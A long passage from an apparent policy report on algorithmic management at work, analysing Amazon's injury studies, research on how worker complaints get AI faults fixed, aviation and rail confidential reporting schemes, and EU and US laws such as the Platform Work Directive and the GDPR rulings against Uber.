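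The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause on speed-related discipline and to try more generous time off at a few facilities. The leaders refused, worried about "negatively impacting rate/productivity and the ability to deliver on time to customers". They later told the team to find ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries, and had another team check its findings. The second team suggested that the injuries reflected workers' "frailty".

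The project team also proposed sending write-ups to the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent. Amazon made that change in October 2020 but has since gone back to 5 percent. The committee therefore overstates its case when it writes in its summary that Amazon made no policy changes in response to the project.

A second internal study, Project Elderwand, looked for a safe limit on repetitive movements. In 2021 it estimated that pickers could make 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or 194 an hour, before their risk of back injury rose, according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. If each item takes one movement, the rate of over 200 items an hour that workers reported for new pickers is slightly above that limit, and the peak rate of 420 is more than double it. Amazon tested how a limit would affect customers and decided against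 one.

Amazon rejects most of this account. It calls Soteria an inaccurate document that it never used, and says its own economists found the analysis flawed. It says Elderwand tested forced breaks, which proved ineffective. It also points out that between 2019 and 2023 its US recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent and its lost-time injury rate fell by 75 percent, even as deliveries got faster. Washington State cited the company for hazardous work, but after six weeks of testimony a judge dismissed the citations, ruling that the state had not shown the pace to be hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

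The criticism of Soteria has some merit. The pandemic changed many things at once, and people may have reported fewer minor injuries because they were avoiding clinics. A worker who is already in pain may slow down, receive a write-up and only then report the injury, so the write-up could predict the injury without causing it. The fall in injury rates is a weaker argument. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so delivery speed is poor evidence of how fast a picker has to move. Even if forced breaks failed to protect people's backs, a limit on the number of movements might have worked.

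Amazon's refusal to test more time off at a few sites is harder to defend than its refusal to adopt the policy everywhere. If its leaders doubted Soteria's statistics, a trial at randomly chosen warehouses was the obvious way to find out whether the team was right.

Formal oversight did examine this possible fault. Amazon's analysts studied it, Washington's inspectors issued citations over it, and a judge heard the evidence and was not persuaded. Amazon's leaders would have learned little from pickers who sneaked extra rest that they had not already learned from Soteria. They either disbelieved the concern or thought a remedy would cost too much.

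Committee staff learned of a third internal study, from 2022, only because witnesses had discussed it in the Washington case. It found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries at one kind of robotic warehouse, and a weak one or none at several other types of site. An Amazon witness called the study unreliable because it did not account for differences such as how long people had worked there.

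## Reporting channels and which workers get faults fixed

Workers who report a fault openly may be heard and then ignored, as Amazon's injury analysts were. Their chances of getting it fixed seem to depend on how much power they have, what they are complaining about and which channel they use.

The main evidence comes from *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024). The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from the press. Of its 577 incidents, they kept 71 from 2008 to 2023 in which AI harmed workers and the party responsible was their employer or a platform they depended on for income. They counted an incident as fixed if the employer corrected the system, stopped using it or compensated the people harmed. They assumed there had been no fix if they found no evidence of one.

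### Six fixes out of seven

Seventy-one varied incidents are too few for most statistical methods, so Nedzhvetskaya and Tan used qualitative comparative analysis, which treats each incident as a combination of yes-or-no conditions:

1. Coders record which conditions each incident meets. Here they asked whether the workers had expertise in the matter, whether they had labour market power (a protected profession or above-average pay), and whether they responded by complaining, suing, protesting or going to the media.
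2. The analyst groups incidents that share a combination and calculates what proportion ended in a fix.
3. If two combinations differ in only one condition and both usually lead to a fix, the analyst drops that condition as irrelevant.

For algorithmic management, the remaining combination was labour market power plus a response. Employers fixed six of the seven incidents that fitted it. In one of the seven, Houston teachers sued their school district over an evaluation system that, they argued, denied them due process before dismissal. In another, an algorithm at Stanford's medical centre allocated just 7 of 5,000 Covid-19 vaccines to medical residents, who were treating Covid patients, and the residents protested in an open letter.

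Nedzhvetskaya and Tan also compared the routes that workers took in algorithmic management cases:

| Route | Workers | Incidents fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | With both expertise and labour market power | 3 of 3 |
| Legal action | Without expertise in the matter | 7 of 9 |
| Collective action | Without expertise in the matter | 2 of 3 |

They suggest that employers listen to powerful workers' internal complaints, while less powerful workers have to sue or protest. This is plausible, but the groups are very small and don't consistently match workers' power. The Houston teachers are among the nine legal cases and the Stanford doctors among the three collective ones, although both had labour market power. One of the three internal complaints was about software for assessing PhD applicants at the University of Texas, which isn't really a case of managing workers.

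The 86 percent fix rate is based on only seven incidents, so one different outcome would have cut it to 71 percent. Even if the seven were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 percent to almost 100 percent. That range includes the 47 percent fix rate that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report for all algorithmic management incidents.

The perfect success rate of internal complaints is the least reliable figure because, as Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge, outsiders rarely hear about an internal complaint unless it succeeds. Workers whose complaints fail may give up, or they may go to a lawyer or a journalist, and the incident then counts as a lawsuit or a media campaign. This happened even to powerful workers. In three incidents involving AI that did workers' tasks rather than managing them, experts complained internally and their employers ignored them until the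 media took an interest.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives an overall fix rate of 26 percent, but rates of 43 to 54 percent for the three main types of harm, and the only other type had too few incidents (three) to lower the average that far. The 26 percent is probably a mistake, because the paper's "coverage" figures imply a rate of about 46 percent. Coverage in this method normally means a combination's share of all fixed incidents, so a combination with six fixes and 18.2 percent coverage implies 33 fixes in total, as do the other coverage figures. The text also puts the success rate of legal action at 86 percent, which is impossible with nine cases. The table's 78 percent, or seven out of nine, is more likely to be right.

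A fix reported in the press may not last, or even happen. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan note that Starbucks promised to stop making the same employees close a shop late at night and reopen it early the next morning, but later reporting found that it had not done so. The Houston and Stanford cases come close to showing that workers' objections can improve a management algorithm, but the paper records only whether a fix followed, not how much it helped anyone.

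Less powerful workers did succeed with internal complaints about recommendation and moderation software. In four incidents, people who depended on a platform to reach customers complained to it, and the platform fixed the problem each time. In one, YouTube had cut off a conference's livestream that broke none of its rules. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan point out that fixing errors like this is in management's interest. The same selection problem applies, but these cases suggest that workers without much power can still get a fault fixed when the software fails to meet the company's own standards.

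### Looking for design faults in incident reports

Researchers can also use incidents to look for faults that recur across many workplaces. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find which of 1,256 incidents from the same database had happened at work. They then matched these to specific tasks, such as drafting a legal document, which left 214.

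Separately, 202 workers chose the traits they wanted in an AI system for tasks they knew well, from 12 pairs of opposites such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. The language model read news reports of each incident and judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of the preferred trait, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the preferred one. By this test, 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6 percent) resulted from a mismatch with workers' preferences. The most common mismatch was a system that gave basic answers when workers wanted precise ones.

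The percentage is less informative than it sounds. The workers surveyed were not the workers in the incidents. Almost any AI mistake can be described as a lack of precision, and few people would ask for an imprecise system, so almost any mistake can count as a mismatch with what workers want. The study also did not compare these systems with ones that caused no incident. If 80 percent of those also differed from what workers wanted, a mismatch would be nearly useless for predicting harm. Two researchers largely agreed with the model's judgements of the news reports, but their agreement does not show that the mismatches caused the incidents.

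The Amazon Flex case also shows why it matters which workers are asked. The company's software dismissed delivery drivers with little human involvement and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues classify this as a human-resources task, so they compare the software with the preferences of human-resources staff, who wanted it to be explainable. Drivers would probably have wanted that too, but they might have cared more about not losing their jobs because of traffic. An Amazon engineer quoted in the study said the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage". If that was the company's view, it already knew the system was harming drivers.

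De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the mismatched tasks to developers, because a separate survey of 197 developers found that they preferred different traits than workers did. But those developers had not necessarily built the systems involved, so the method is better for suggesting what to investigate than for assigning blame. A company could also apply it to its own workers' complaints, which would include faults too ordinary to make the news.

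### How pilots came to report their mistakes

A company that wants such complaints has to persuade people to make them, and aviation has the longest experience of doing so. The channels in the table differ mainly in who reads the reports and what that reader can do about them. The last channel is a possible design rather than an established one.

| Channel | What goes in | Who reads it | What protects the reporter | What comes out |
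|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary reports of hazards and mistakes | Analysts outside the regulator | NASA removes names, and the regulator can't use the reports to punish people | Alerts, research and a public database |
| Company programmes for airlines and railroads | Reports from one company's employees | A joint team from the company, the union and the regulator | An agreement limiting discipline | Changes at that company |
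| Hospital research on workarounds | Nurses' observed or described conduct | Researchers | Researchers can withhold names | Causes for the hospital to remove |
| Union or works council | Members' complaints | Workers' representatives | Representatives can pool complaints | Demands and agreements |
| Elected AI monitor | Complaints about software, checked against records | A trained colleague | The monitor can withhold names, but would need job protection | Requests for corrections or trials |

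In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, adds that the airline had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

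The FAA started a safety reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that a different organisation had to receive them. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the programme averaged about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. Sending reports to NASA instead of the FAA probably helped a great deal, but the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong promises of immunity, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

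Two analysts screen every report within five working days and may phone the reporter for details. NASA then removes anything that could identify people, returns the reporter's name slip as proof of filing, and destroys the original. When a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it, but can't order them to. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might misread. In another case, reports of blinding glare from a solar power plant in the California desert reached the state's energy commission, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

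By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. It does not verify the reports, so they can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

The legal protection has limits that matter to anyone copying it. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using a report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the agency learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had a clean record for the past five years. Most workarounds wouldn't qualify because they are deliberate, as when a warehouse picker scans copied barcodes instead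 of visiting the shelves. The policy also restricts only the regulator, whereas a picker has to fear punishment by her employer.

### When the employer already has the log

Airlines have their own reporting programmes, in which the company agrees to respond to most reports with training and corrections instead of discipline. By the end of 2008, more than 70 American operators had nearly 170 of them. But according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), pilots' programmes had lapsed at four airlines because the airlines and unions disagreed about whether a company could ever penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. Both sides said they supported the programmes. If even pilots and airlines can disagree over discipline, warehouse managers and workers can't rely on a shared interest in safety to resolve the question.

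These programmes exclude intentional falsification, which is reasonable when a mechanic signs for an inspection that never took place. In a warehouse, the same exclusion would probably cover scanning copied barcodes and faking a phone's location. So a worker could safely report a badly planned route, but not the trick she used to avoid it. An employer that wants to hear about such tricks could promise not to punish workers for the ones they report, except those that involve theft or endanger other people.

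American freight railroads raised a related objection to the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, a rail scheme modelled on NASA's. They were willing to protect workers who reported something new, but not those who reported a violation the company already knew about. Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023) quotes the industry's concern that people would report such "known events" simply to avoid discipline. The concern is fair, since the scheme is meant to uncover unknown hazards.

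Under algorithmic management, though, almost everything could count as a known event, because the scanner has already recorded the slow hour and the app has recorded the refused trip. If protection ended wherever the employer had a record, it would cover very little. The employer usually doesn't know the reason for the conduct, so a better rule would protect workers who give a reason that somebody can check. An employer could still discipline a worker on evidence it had gathered before the report.

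The logs also make it harder to keep complaints confidential. Even with the picker's name removed, a complaint that a route passed the same shelf three times on Tuesday could identify her to anyone who can search the scans. An outside reader might have to combine several complaints, or leave out the day, before passing them on.

### What the railroads could fix

The major freight railroads all agreed to join the scheme in March 2023, but Norfolk Southern's one-year trial covered members of just two unions in three cities (Fortune, 2024). The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a trial at three terminals of an unnamed railroad. Each terminal had a review team with two members from each of two unions, a manager, a member of the safety department and a government inspector.

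Many employees still doubted that their reports would stay confidential and would not lead to discipline. Team members suspected that the trial's planned 12-month length made this worse, because the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Many reports also lacked the detail needed to analyse them easily. One team corrected outdated terminology at its own terminal and agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but it did not propose a wider correction. Similarly, a warehouse or depot that handled complaints locally could fix a software fault for its own workers and leave it in place everywhere else.

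In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) examined the scheme across many railroads and classified 232 corrective actions. About 44 percent were administrative, such as a notice or a changed procedure, 27 percent were symbolic, such as a sign, and only 15.5 percent were engineering changes. Review teams could often produce a sign themselves, but needed senior managers' approval for anything expensive. In a warehouse, a similar team might get a notice posted reminding workers to report conveyor stoppages, while the software went on counting the stopped minutes against them.

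Railroads in the scheme had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently, and Multer and colleagues could not rule out other causes. Only one of the railroads they studied formally tracked its corrections and safety results. A company that adopted a similar channel for its management software would have trouble showing that a correction had worked unless it recorded the metric and the outcome before making the correction.

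### Reading nurses' workarounds

Some hospitals learn from workarounds that nobody reports. Nurses often have to scan barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a drug. According to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, Koppel and colleagues documented 15 types of workaround in this process, such as attaching patients' barcodes to computer carts and carrying several patients' pre-scanned medicines at once. This closely resembles the warehouse trick of scanning copied barcodes.

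Koppel and colleagues looked for the causes of rule-breaking as well as the rule-breaking itself, and documented 31 causes. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, describes inflexible systems, poor maintenance and problems with the supply of working barcodes for drugs and wristbands. If a wristband won't scan, a nurse may have to choose between following the procedure and giving the medicine on time.

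The workaround can still be dangerous, because scanning a barcode on a cart makes it easier to give a drug to the wrong patient. The hospital has good reason to stop it, but if it doesn't also repair the scanner or replace the wristband, nurses will soon need another workaround.

Observation can uncover conduct that nurses would not think to report. Once a nurse has got the medicine to the patient, the problem is solved for that shift, and reporting it would take time from the next patient. Nurses can also work around the reporting rules themselves. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, includes a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. A fall in reported errors may therefore mean only that people are reporting fewer of them.

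Researchers in four Dutch hospitals recorded workarounds between 2014 and 2016 through disguised observation, which conceals the observer's real purpose. Their paper, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, argues that identifying workarounds is essential for designing software that fits nurses' work. An Amazon worker would have reason to distrust this method if the observer worked for Amazon. Outside researchers might learn more if they told the company what caused the workarounds but not who used them, provided the company let them in and let them publish.

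### Representatives who can bargain

Unions helped to make the aviation and rail channels credible, and unlike a reporting system, they can also negotiate. So can works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm and which have legal consultation rights in many European countries. A representative can pool forty complaints about a target so that no worker has to put her name to one. If the employer refuses to change the target, a union may also be able to call a strike.

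Bargaining can begin before a company installs the software. In 2023 striking Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI to write and revise scripts. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan mention this case but exclude such disputes because their data cover only AI already in use, so their figures leave out some of the most effective collective action.

Representatives have their own biases. The Colorado drivers' union, for example, often preferred extreme cases to averages. Representatives also answer to the workers who elect them, so they have less reason to pursue a fault that harms only customers or a small group of colleagues. A union may agree to leave a bad metric in place in return for higher pay, which can be a fair deal for its members. Many couriers and drivers are contractors with no works council.

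An elected AI monitor would have the narrower job of collecting coworkers' complaints about the software, comparing them with its records and asking management for corrections. The railroads' experience suggests that the monitor would need time and training. Most members of the railroads' review teams could spend only a small part of their time on the scheme, and many struggled with the analysis. Metro-North, a passenger railroad near New York, hired a full-time manager to prepare data for its team, a practice Multer and colleagues recommend. The company appointed that manager, so the example is little evidence for or against electing the monitor.

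The monitor would also need to see the targets and how the software calculates them. Without this access, she could only pass on complaints that management was already free to ignore, yet the company could still cite her as proof that someone was checking the system.

### Shared problems and conflicts of interest

Confidential reports work best when the person who receives them would want to fix the fault. Airlines want to avoid crashes, and so do pilots, who could die in one. Warehouse workers and managers also share some problems, such as a scanner that logs people out or a route that wastes everybody's time. An independent body could also spot faults that several companies share, as NASA does with reports from pilots. If such a body had collected complaints from drivers for Amazon, Uber and Lyft, it might have noticed sooner that giving work to the nearest driver caused crowding at all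 three.

Reporting a problem with pace or pay may not get it fixed, because the company may prefer things as they are. If a picker reports that her target leaves no time to go to the toilet, a manager may believe her and still prefer the target. Confidentiality would protect her from punishment, but would give the company no new reason to change. Her report could even hurt her colleagues if it revealed a faster method, because the company could then raise everyone's target (the ratchet effect). She and her colleagues need someone who can bargain for a lower target, or a rule that an outside authority will enforce.

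Many faults involve both kinds of problem. When a conveyor belt stops for ten minutes, the warehouse and its packers both want it running again, and a confidential report to the maintenance team may be enough to get it fixed. But they may disagree about whether those ten minutes should count against the packers' hourly rate, and the company could repair the belt the same afternoon while leaving that dispute unresolved for years.

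## Legal rights that let workers challenge management algorithms

Workers who can't bargain over a target may still have legal options. The most detailed law on algorithmic management is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise paid work through an app or website and use software to monitor workers or make decisions about them. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. According to press reports, only four met the deadline.

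Its best-known rule presumes that a person is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The rules on algorithms are separate, and several also protect the self-employed. Most of them depend on somebody asking a question or making a complaint, so a fault that shows only in workers' workarounds can easily go undetected.

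| Provision | What triggers it | Could it pick up a fault that shows only in workarounds? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 9) | Starting work, a change to the system, or a request | No, but it can help workers explain what they are working around |
| Human oversight (Article 10) | An evaluation at least every two years | Yes, if the evaluators look for workarounds |
| Human review (Article 11) | A worker's request | No |
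| Safety assessment (Article 12) | The platform's own duty | Yes, if the conduct leaves a trace, such as a GPS track |
| Consultation (Article 13) | A plan to introduce or substantially change a system | Only if representatives know of the workaround and raise it |
| Private channels (Article 20) | Nothing, since they must always be open | Among workers, but the platform may not read the messages |
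| Protection from retaliation (Articles 22 and 23) | A complaint, a legal case or the use of another right | No |

### Seeing the system

Article 9 of the Directive requires a platform to tell workers which automated systems it uses, the main parameters behind their decisions and how much each parameter counts. The platform must also explain how a worker's behaviour affects those decisions, and its grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment. Workers get a short version of this information by their first day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for a detailed version at any time.

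This disclosure should replace some of the guesswork on workers' forums. A courier could ask whether refusing an order raises the fee. But the platform must state an aim only for its monitoring. For automated decisions, it must disclose the parameters and their weights, but not the objective. A courier might learn that distance counts most in assigning orders, but not how the company trades delivery time against safety.

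A general description also can't show what happened on a particular trip. A company could truthfully list the place, the time and the chance of cancellation as the main influences on pay without telling a driver who received £32 of a £64 fare that it had kept half. Colorado's 2024 law on ride-hailing, SB24-075, instead requires companies to disclose what the passenger paid and what the driver received, and a companion law sets similar rules for delivery apps. Drivers there can calculate the company's share of each fare themselves, whereas British drivers needed access requests and a team of researchers. Drivers still can't tell from the figures why the company kept half of one fare and a tenth of the next, so they would benefit from both kinds of disclosure.

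The GDPR, which applies without any national law, already lets people demand a copy of their data and, under Article 15, meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by London drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the drivers wanted to know how the software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court largely granted their requests and required the companies to disclose the factors involved and their weighting at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision.

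Uber had argued that the information was a trade secret and would help people evade its fraud checks, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The court held that this could not justify withholding everything. Uber's worry is reasonable for exact thresholds, but a driver can find out that Uber has wrongly counted a detour without knowing how many detours trigger an alarm. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a credit-scoring case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that companies claiming trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

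The Amsterdam court also limited the right to decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator granted a request in such a case in 2020. The Directive would close this gap for platform workers because it also covers decisions that software only supports.

The drivers won in court but did not get their explanations promptly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not complied in the cases of two dismissed drivers. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. The drivers' union, ADCU, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information.

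### Quotas in American warehouses

Warehouse workers mostly fall outside the Platform Work Directive because their employers are not labour platforms, but California and New York have passed laws specifically for them. California's AB 701, in force since 2022, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since 2023, require large warehouse employers to tell each worker in writing what their quota is and what may happen if they miss it. Employers may not enforce a quota that leaves no time for legally required breaks or using the toilet. Workers can also request their own speed data and, in New York, six months of combined figures for colleagues in similar jobs.

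Under these laws, a picker who opens a menu screen to hide a trip to the toilet could instead complain that her quota is illegal. The laws would help less if a picker suspects that the software keeps sending her popcorn machines, because the data would cover how fast she and her colleagues worked but not what they were handling.

In June 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying that it had no fixed quotas and judged people over time against how their whole site performed. The objection has some merit, because Amazon can't announce next week's target in advance if it depends on everyone's output. But it could disclose the formula, last week's figure and the rank at which discipline begins. Workers whose jobs depend on a ranking need this information as much as workers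 with fixed quotas need to know their quotas.

### Contesting a decision

Article 11 of the Directive entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports, and to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A worker can then demand a review, which the platform has two weeks to answer. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. It must also take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, including changing the software if appropriate, so one worker's complaint could fix the problem for everyone.

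The platform has two weeks to reply to a worker's request for review, but it must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. If the worker takes ten days to request a review, the platform could reply on time but after the correction deadline has passed. Governments could fix this mismatch in their national laws.

Reviews work best when a worker can contest a single decision. Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that a freelancer whose profile slowly slips down the search results may never see such a decision. The freelancer gets fewer invitations, but the cause may be weak demand, clients' preferences or a change to the profile rather than the ranking. Wang suggests that platforms keep dated records linking changes in a worker's ranking to the work available at the time.

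Low pay raises a similar problem. Under the Directive, pricing an individual job counts as an automated decision, so a courier could ask the platform to explain a €3 offer. But she would have to ask about each offer separately, and an offer doesn't infringe a self-employed person's rights merely by being low. The platform may have hundreds of refusals on file that suggest the same fault, but Article 11 doesn't require it to look at them.

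The case for reviewing suspensions is stronger, since a mistake can cost someone their whole income. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that nearly a third of the platform workers Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey was small and relied on workers' own accounts, but a competent person reviewing each case first could probably have prevented many of these deactivations. The Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.

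The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and in August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking that rule. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020 with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber had temporarily suspended some drivers because its systems flagged them as having taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete.

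Both are familiar workarounds and easy to misread. A driver who avoids a closed road leaves much the same GPS track as one who is cheating the passenger. The regulator objected that nobody at Uber had considered the drivers' cases before the software cut off their income, but it did not hold that drivers were entitled to take detours.

Uber said it would appeal and called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It told Reuters that such suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which the regulator disputes. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or overturn large fines of this kind. The fine may deter other companies, but even if it survives, the ruling on automated decisions came six years after the complaint, far too late to work as a warning system. The regulator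 had acted sooner on other parts of the complaint. CNIL reports that the regulator fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

Requiring human review also achieves little if the reviewer simply approves what the software suggests. Uber told the Amsterdam court that its staff had reviewed the drivers' dismissals, but Eurofound reports that the court found these reviews symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one of the Uber cases, describes meaningful human involvement in every dismissal. That is hard to reconcile with the outcome. The court granted explanations only for fully automated decisions, yet by Metikoš's account it refused only one driver's request.

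The Directive is meant to prevent token reviews. Reviewers must have the training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. But the Directive requires only "sufficient human resources" and sets no minimum time for each case. A reviewer who has to meet a quota, as content moderators do, might confirm nearly all of the software's decisions.

### When the decision is a price

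The collective claim that drivers' representatives brought against Uber in 2026 would extend the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions from suspensions to everyday pay and dispatch. The published summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, argues that Uber makes an unlawful automated decision whenever its software sets a driver's pay or chooses who is offered a trip. The claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020.

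Working for the claimant, the economic consultancy Oxera used data from access requests to estimate drivers' losses. It found that 66.7 percent of the British drivers in its data had lost hourly income, losing an average of £5,337 a year. In the Netherlands, 48 percent had lost income, losing an average of €7,508. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of the case. They also imply that slightly more than half of the Dutch drivers did not lose income.

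The case may depend largely on whether the pay for one trip affects a driver significantly enough for the GDPR's restriction to apply. A pound less on one fare hardly matters, but a pound less on each of thousands of trips can be a serious loss. Uber could also argue that its automated decisions fall under the exception for those necessary for a contract, since no human could price every trip. If the drivers win, a court will have ruled on the pay system itself, which might never be examined if complaints were reviewed individually.

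### Checks that don't wait for a complaint

Article 10 of the Directive requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect workers. Article 12 requires them to assess the risks of accidents, mental strain and physical strain. These reviews are the Directive's best chance of catching a fault that nobody reports. Evaluators might notice that couriers keep refusing orders from one restaurant, or that riders often go the wrong way down the same one-way street.

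However, neither article requires evaluators to study workarounds. A platform could examine only complaints and average earnings and still claim to have complied. Article 10 requires a correction only if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or finds that decisions infringed someone's rights. A route that wastes time meets neither condition, though the platform would have its own reasons to fix it.

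Article 12 is stricter. It forbids platforms to use these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health, though courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue. It protects only employees and people who should count as employees, so it excludes genuinely self-employed riders, even though they face the same traffic.

The EU's AI Act would bring some of these checks to warehouses and offices. It classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit people, monitor their performance, allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or decide on promotions and dismissals. Employers must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also inform workers and their representatives before using it. A worker can request an explanation of the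 system's role in a decision that seriously affects her.

EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027. Even then, they may not cover the simplest and most common metrics. The Act regulates AI, and a program that only divides scans by hours may not count as AI, even if a worker can lose her job over the result.

### Talking to other workers

Article 20 of the Directive requires platforms to give workers a way to contact one another and their representatives privately, and forbids platforms from monitoring what they say. Couriers can already use Facebook groups and forums, but new recruits may not know which one to join, and companies may be reading the open ones. A channel that reaches everyone on the platform could also help workers pool pay records, as workers did for the audits of Uber and Shipt.

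The same privacy would protect drivers planning to log off together to create an artificial shortage. Platforms can reasonably object to having to host conversations they can't read. But they would still see the mass log-off in their own data and could change the surge formula without knowing who organised it. A company that wants to learn about faults workers discuss in these conversations will have to give them a reason to report those faults.

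### Representatives and experts

Article 13 of the Directive requires a platform to inform and consult employees' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice, and the platform must cover reasonable costs if it has more than 250 workers in the country. This addresses the difficulty Shipt's workers had in finding somebody who could analyse the formula. Consultation also lets a representative describe a workaround without naming the people who use it.

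During consultation, the platform has to hear the representatives' objections, but it can go ahead anyway. A bad metric that has been in place for years doesn't trigger a consultation, because nothing is changing, so representatives may have to wait for the evaluation held every two years. They can still ask for detailed information about the system at any time.

Article 17 also requires platforms to disclose how many people work through them and how active those people are, and to provide average hours and income on request. Representatives could use these figures to check a complaint like the British drivers' claim that Uber had recruited too many people, but the figures would not show how pay varied between trips.

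Representatives of self-employed couriers have much narrower rights. They can get information about the systems and request reviews, but only to protect couriers' personal data. The Directive gives them no right to consultation or to an expert at the platform's expense.

### No right to evade

Articles 22 and 23 of the Directive protect workers from punishment for making a complaint, bringing a case or exercising their other rights under it. A courier who thinks she lost her account in retaliation can demand the reasons in writing. If she then shows a court facts that point to retaliation, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. California's warehouse law is simpler for the worker because it presumes retaliation if the employer punishes her within 90 days of a complaint about a quota or her first request for data that year.

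A courier who writes to the platform that a route is dangerous therefore has legal protection, but one who quietly takes another route does not. None of these laws creates a general right to evade a management algorithm, with good reason, since such a right could also cover fake locations and false deliveries. But some workers can explain a fault only by admitting how they got round it, and the platform could then say it was punishing the workaround rather than the complaint. The Directive offers no protection like the limited immunity that pilots receive when they report their own mistakes.

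Other laws sometimes protect collective resistance. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The system treated every absence alike, so it could penalize strikers without detecting a strike. The Directive also bans platforms from using these systems to predict who will take part in collective action.

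Punishing refusals may also carry a legal risk for the platform. Courts deciding whether someone is an employee must look at how the work is actually organised, including the use of automated systems, so blocking couriers for refusing too many orders may help them prove that the platform controls their work.

### After the deadline

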